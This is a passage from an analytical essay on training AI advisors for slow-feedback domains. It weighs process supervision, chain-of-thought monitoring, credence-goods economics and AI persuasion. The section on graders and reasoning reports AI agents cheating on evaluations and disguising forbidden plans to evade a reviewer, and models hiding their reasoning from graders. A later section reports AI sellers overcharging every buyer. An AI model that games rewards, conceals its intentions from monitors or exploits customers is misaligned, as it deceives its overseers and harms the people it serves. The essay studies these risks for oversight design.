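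Skills also carry over between subjects. In the rubric experiment, a model trained only on medical research plans improved its scores on machine learning goals by 15 per cent. It also did better on a broad set of scientific preprints than a model trained on preprints. Tong and colleagues trained a judge only on computer science papers, and its accuracy at predicting citations in physics rose from 64.4 to 70.9 per cent. These results suggest that some habits of good planning and some signs of influential work are common across subjects. However, both experiments used the same kind of signal for training and testing, so neither shows transfer from fast results to slow ones.

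The failed papers in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues are the best evidence against easy transfer. The agents could do the engineering, where errors show up quickly, but they chose poor experiments. GPT-5 scored 27.7 per cent on the five citation levels, where guessing would score about 20, which also suggests that a generally capable model still has a good deal to learn from outcomes. Kale and colleagues' judge may have done better partly because it learned which topics attract citations.

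Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, where experts agree on what counts as success, from fuzzy ones, where they may not. They point out that seemingly crisp tasks often contain judgment calls. An agent testing a model for bad behaviour, for example, must decide which behaviours to look for. Training on crisp work may therefore exercise some of the judgment that strategy needs. A developer could measure this effect by training one model only on quickly checked tasks and another on judgments as well, then testing both on forecasts that look progressively further ahead. I think we would learn more about slow work from such a test than from another comparison between academic fields.

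### Why graders should not read the model's reasoning

In 2023, OpenAI recommended giving feedback on each step of a model's chain of thought, partly because this should make the reasoning easier to follow. But in its guidelines of 29 September 2026, OpenAI said that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

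Grading a model's reasoning may teach it to hide what it is thinking. Suppose an AI advisor reasons privately that a market survey is unreliable but that the judge won't check it, and then cites the survey in its memo. A grader who reads the reasoning gives the AI a low score. The AI can raise that score by dropping the survey, or by using it without writing down its doubts. If training reinforces the second habit, the memo is just as bad and the grader can no longer see those doubts. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) similarly describes a model that writes down its intention to cheat as easier to monitor than one that leaves it out.

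Unedited reasoning can help reveal cheating, as it did with Anthropic's automated researchers. Chen and colleagues had an AI monitor search the agents' full records, including their chains of thought, and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of the cheating involved rerunning the same method in the hope of a lucky score. In eight cases, an agent tried to get a forbidden plan past the reviewer. One agent disguised the plan in its proposal, but its record showed it reasoning that it could "defend it as a generic pressure pattern" if it varied the wording enough.

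This conflict rules out rewarding each line of a model's private reasoning, as a developer would do by training its chain of thought with OpenAI's step-trained reward model. Even DeepSeek's reward for reasoning in one language puts some pressure on the text a monitor would read. A developer can still have monitors read the reasoning, as long as she doesn't use their findings as rewards, and she can penalise cheating that shows up in the model's actions.

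MONA and Karnofsky's version of process supervision can avoid the conflict, because the overseer can approve or reject a proposed action without grading the thinking behind it. Rubric grading can avoid it too, as when Goel and colleagues let their model think without limit and graded only the plan. Stuhlmüller and Byun's version can also avoid it if each component produces a written result for people to judge and the developer doesn't grade any private reasoning inside the component.

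When the AI's reasoning is kept private from the grader, she may not know why it wants to send an email or enter a market. She can require a justification in the proposal, though the AI may learn to exaggerate. A separate monitor can compare the justification with the private reasoning and alert people when the two disagree, without changing the reward. The grader can still give detailed feedback by scoring the market estimate, the costs and the timetable separately, as in a rubric.

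## Whether buyers can tell which AI gives better advice

If clients in a field where outcomes arrive slowly can't tell good advice from slightly worse advice, a developer may not lose business by supervising process. But clients still have to choose a developer, so developers will compete on whatever clients can see.

### How long a small advantage stays hidden

Take again the two advisors whose recommended products succeed 50 per cent of the time (Team A's) and 55 per cent (Team B's). A buyer who doesn't know these rates has to estimate them from finished launches. Researchers usually accept a 5 per cent chance of seeing a difference where there is none, and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. By that standard, she needs about

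7.85 × (0.55 × 0.45 + 0.50 × 0.50) / 0.05²

launches from each advisor, or roughly 1,600. (The 7.85 comes from the two error rates.) A company that launches one product a year on each advisor's recommendation would need 1,600 years.

A buyer can settle for less proof than a researcher because she has to hire somebody and can pick the advisor with the better record. After ten launches each, she will pick the better advisor about 59 per cent of the time, a little better than tossing a coin. The table shows how the numbers change with the size of the better advisor's advantage. The last column assumes ten launches a year from each advisor and a five-year wait for results.

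| Better advisor's success rate (the other's is 50%) | Launches from each to detect a difference | Launches from each to pick the better one 90% of the time | Years needed to pick it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 9,800 | 2,050 | 210 |
| 55% | 1,600 | 330 | 38 |
| 60% | 390 | 80 | 13 |
| 70% | 90 | 19 | 7 |

A buyer would notice a very large advantage within a decade, but noticing an advantage of five percentage points could take longer than the buyer's career. Even so, if each success earns £10 million, a client with two launches a year loses an average of £1 million a year by hiring Team A.

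Because Team B can't prove its advantage, Team A has less commercial reason to abandon process supervision, even if Team B's advice is better. This is separate from the argument that scarce results keep the gap in quality small, because here the gap exists but Team A doesn't lose business over it.

### Sellers who know more than their customers

Economists have studied such markets since 1973, when Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term "credence goods" and gave repair services as a typical example. A driver whose car runs again can't tell whether it needed the new part. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) count lawyers and financial advisors, along with doctors and mechanics, as sellers of credence goods.

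Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, reduce the problem to a simple model. A customer doesn't know whether her problem is minor or major, but the seller finds out by examining it. A cheap treatment cures only the minor problem, while an expensive one cures both. The seller can undertreat her by giving her the cheap treatment when she needs the expensive one, or overtreat her by giving her the expensive treatment when the cheap one would do. The seller can also overcharge her by giving her the cheap treatment and billing for the expensive one. She discovers only undertreatment, because her problem remains only in that case.

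A company that sells AI advice has a similar choice. It can answer a question with a quick memo, or spend far more on computing to search and check for days. The client may not know which one she needs or which one she got.

Two rules can protect the customer. Under liability, the seller must provide a treatment good enough to solve her problem. Under verifiability, the customer can check which treatment she received, so the seller can't bill for another. Dulleck and Kerschbamer prove that either rule is enough to make sellers treat every customer efficiently, provided customers are alike and stay with the seller who examined them.

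Verifiability works through prices. Suppose the cheap treatment costs the seller 2 and the expensive one costs 6. At prices of 3 and 7, the seller earns 1 either way and has no reason to lie. At prices of 4 and 7, the seller earns 2 on the cheap treatment and 1 on the expensive one, so it will give everyone the cheap one. Customers who work this out will avoid sellers with the second set of prices, and competition will push all sellers towards earning the same margin on both treatments.

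Liability makes the seller responsible for the result, while verifiability lets the customer inspect what the seller did. If the two worked equally well, a client who couldn't wait five years for results could rely on inspecting the work.

### Sixteen versions of the same market

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter tested the theory on 936 students in *The Economics of Credence Goods* (2011). The students played 16 rounds in groups of four buyers and four sellers. The treatments cost the seller 2 and 6, a cure was worth 10 to the buyer, and half the buyers had the major problem. Anyone who didn't trade received 1.6. The researchers varied whether sellers were liable, whether buyers could verify the treatment, whether buyers could choose among the four sellers, and whether they could recognise a seller from earlier rounds.

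The table covers the markets where buyers could not recognise sellers. Efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that the players achieved.

| Protection | Buyers who traded, one assigned seller | Buyers who traded, choice of four | Efficiency, one assigned seller | Efficiency, choice of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 73% | 18% | 13% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 88% | 16% | 34% |
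| Liability | 82% | 99% | 84% | 92% |
| Both | 82% | 98% | 81% | 88% |

Liability worked much as the theory predicts, but verifiability did little to reduce undertreatment. When buyers were assigned one seller and verifiability was their only protection, sellers undertreated 60 per cent of those with the major problem, compared with 53 per cent when there was no protection. The theory predicts that sellers with verifiable treatments will set equal margins, but they did so only about 4 per cent of the time.

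Competition lowered prices by about two points and drew in more buyers, but it did not make unprotected sellers more honest. They undertreated 73 per cent of the buyers who had the major problem. When buyers could recognise sellers, unprotected sellers overcharged less often, but efficiency did not rise significantly.

These results favour protection based on outcomes, which is the hardest kind to provide when outcomes arrive slowly. In the experiment, an uncured buyer knew at once that the seller had undertreated her. But if even Team B's products fail 45 per cent of the time, a failed launch is weak evidence of bad advice, and a developer who had to compensate every client whose launch failed would mostly be insuring them against bad luck. A contract could make the developer liable for errors that someone can check early, such as an invented source or a wrong sum, but it would protect the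 client only against those errors.

The students also had better feedback than a strategist's clients. After every round, they learned what they had earned. In markets without liability or competition, 57 per cent bought again in the next round after a seller cured them, but only 32 per cent did after a seller undertreated them. If results took five years to arrive, a client might renew the contract several times before she had any reason to leave.

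In the theory, sellers know what the customer needs and may choose to withhold it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer deliberately leave out differences in sellers' ability, which matter when comparing AI advisors. Team A's advisor may be doing the best it can, and a rule that deters cheating won't help a client find a more capable one.

Evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that a customer's knowledge affects what sellers give her. Dulleck and Kerschbamer mention a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a physician or a physician's relative. Physicians may also be healthier or more reluctant to have surgery, so the figure doesn't show how many of the operations were unnecessary.

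### When the seller or the buyer is an AI

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) tested AI sellers in the same kind of market, with a single round and human buyers. The sellers were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instructed to maximise their owner's income. Without liability or verifiability, they gave every buyer the cheap treatment and charged the higher price. Only 15 to 20 per cent of human sellers chose to overcharge.

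Buyers were warier of AI sellers. About two-thirds approached a seller when the sellers were human, and about half or slightly fewer did when they were AIs. Total income was 61 per cent of the maximum with human sellers and 37 or 38 per cent with AIs. The AI sellers nevertheless earned more. Each group of four human sellers made 3.2 on average, and the AIs made between 5.2 and 10. A business could therefore profit by replacing honest staff with an AI, even if its customers were worse off.

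Disclosure changed this in another experiment, where human sellers could hand their decisions to the AI and choose its objective. When buyers couldn't see the objective and had no other protection, 53 per cent of sellers chose a self-interested AI, probably because it set lower prices. When buyers could see it, that share fell to 11 per cent. The share choosing an AI told to maximise the total gain to buyer and seller rose from 20 to 58 per cent, and the market's income rose from 52 to 74 per cent of its maximum.

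This gives Team A some support, because process supervision might be a selling point if clients care how a developer made an AI. But Erlei's buyers could trust the disclosure because the experimenter controlled it. A real client would need an independent auditor to confirm that a developer had trained its advisor as it claimed. Even then, she would learn what the developer had rewarded, but not whether the advisor could spot a bad product.

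Some clients will leave the choice of advisor to another AI. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026), copies of GPT-5.1 played both buyers and sellers for 16 rounds. The AI buyers looked mainly at prices and paid little attention to the incentives those prices gave sellers. In markets with self-interested sellers and no protection for buyers, almost all the buyers were buying by the fourth round, although the sellers nearly always intended to provide less service than they needed.

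Reputation had mixed effects. When the AI buyers could recognise self-interested sellers, the buyers' total income fell from 160 to 55, though they would have made 102 by never buying. When the sellers had no stated objective, recognising them raised the buyers' income from 103 to 184. These were simulations of 15 markets per condition, with one model in every role, so other models might buy more carefully. Still, the results suggest that a company shouldn't expect an AI purchaser to discipline sellers just because it can remember them.

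### Selling as a skill with fast feedback

A client who can't judge the quality of advice can still compare prices and presentations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The AI moved them 4.6 points further than elite debaters did. The debaters had each done about eight hours of paid research, and four were world champions. When 43 of the debaters came back after practising against the AI, it still moved participants 4.1 points further than they did.

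The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words, while the debaters' averaged 54 and took about a minute and a half to write. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters and moved people 4.2 points less than the unrestricted AI. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

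The comparison between the restricted and unrestricted AI is the closest to a contest between two advisors. If its result carries over to business, Team A could lose clients just because its judges reward short, plain memos. Executives may be harder to sway than members of the public. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's advantage over people was smaller, but still present, among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points compared with 7.0).

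Developers can learn how to sell advice much sooner than they can learn how to give better advice. Suppose clients who see both teams' presentations choose Team B 60 per cent of the time. A developer needs only about 200 presentations to detect that preference, by the same standard that required 1,600 launches from each advisor. A busy sales team could give that many presentations in a month. The developer could then reward its AI for signed contracts and renewals, long before any client's product succeeds or fails.

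This gives Team B an advantage that slow feedback doesn't shrink. Team B has plenty of results for training its AI to win five-year contracts, even though it has few for training it to give better five-year advice. Team A can't reward its AI for winning contracts without abandoning process supervision.

Training on approval can also make Team A's advisor more persuasive without making it more accurate. If Team A's judges are easily impressed, its advisor may sell almost as well as Team B's. If Team A hires strict judges who mark down padding and false confidence, the advice may improve while sales fall. Competition could then weaken process supervision even if every developer uses it, by gradually leading them to choose judges who like what clients like.

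### Buyers who pool their results

One client sees too few launches to compare advisors, but a trade association or an insurer might see hundreds. If an industry launched 500 products in a year, half on each advisor's recommendation, someone who collected all the results would pick the better advisor about 87 per cent of the time. But the results would take five years to arrive, and both developers would probably be selling different models by then. The comparison would be useful only if the developer of the better old model also tended to make the better new one.

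Auditors can compare two advisors using fewer products if they give both the same cases. Most of the uncertainty in the 1,600-launch calculation comes from luck, since each advisor's products meet different customers and rivals. An auditor could instead ask both advisors to predict which products in an archive succeeded. Suppose one is right 55 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent, and they agree on nine products out of ten. Only the products they disagree on help the auditor tell them apart, and the better advisor is right about three-quarters of those. Around 30 disagreements are enough to detect the difference, so the auditor needs about 300 finished products instead of 3,200. If the advisors disagreed on 40 per cent of products, the auditor would need about 1,250.

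This seriously limits the claim that nobody will notice a hidden advantage. An auditor with a good archive could publish the comparison within weeks. Team A's advisor would then lose contracts for being worse, and Team B could advertise its lead. But the auditor would have to find products that neither AI had read about, and it is easier to test how well an AI predicts the fate of old products than how well it proposes new ones. Developers would also have a reason to train for the test once clients relied on it.

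Ratings by other clients are cheaper than an audit. Erlei cites a 2023 field experiment by Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter in which online ratings improved what customers got, although letting customers diagnose their own problem did not. Ratings can work well when customers soon find out whether a repair has lasted. But a client who rates a five-year strategy a month after receiving it can report only whether the memo was clear, the staff were polite and the plan seemed sensible. Other buyers would learn from such ratings which advisor is more persuasive.

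### Advantages that work without anyone noticing

A developer that uses its own advisor doesn't have to convince a buyer. Suppose it chooses 200 research projects a year. An advisor that raises the success rate from 50 to 55 per cent gives it ten more successful projects, even if no one can trace them to the advice. The developer can also see all of its own results, and many experiments finish within weeks. Team A could fall behind without losing any clients if the successful projects help Team B build its next model.

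Competition between clients can have a similar effect. If 1,000 companies follow each advisor for ten launches, those that follow Team B's will have about 500 more successes in total. More of Team A's clients will go out of business or have to cut their budgets. Team B's share of the market can then grow even if no company switches advisor because of its own record. With two launches a year and a five-year wait for results, this would take about a decade, and luck would still matter more than advice for any one company.

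In trading, a small advantage pays off much sooner. Suppose two funds each make 1,000 even-money bets, staking 1 per cent of their capital on each. A fund that wins 55 per cent of its bets will typically grow to 2.6 times its original size, while one that wins half will shrink by about 5 per cent. But if the bets settle within a day, trading isn't a slow domain, and Team B would have plenty of results to train on.

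War is a harder case. Tactical systems can learn from simulated battles that end in minutes, but advice to a government on alliances or which weapons to develop may go untested for decades. If the advice is worse than its rival's, the government may lose a war without ever learning why, and it can't switch advisors afterwards as a company can. It also can't confirm beforehand that process supervision has left it no worse off, so it might drop the method merely because it suspects a disadvantage. It could then take on the risks of training on results and gain very little, because there are so few wars to learn from.
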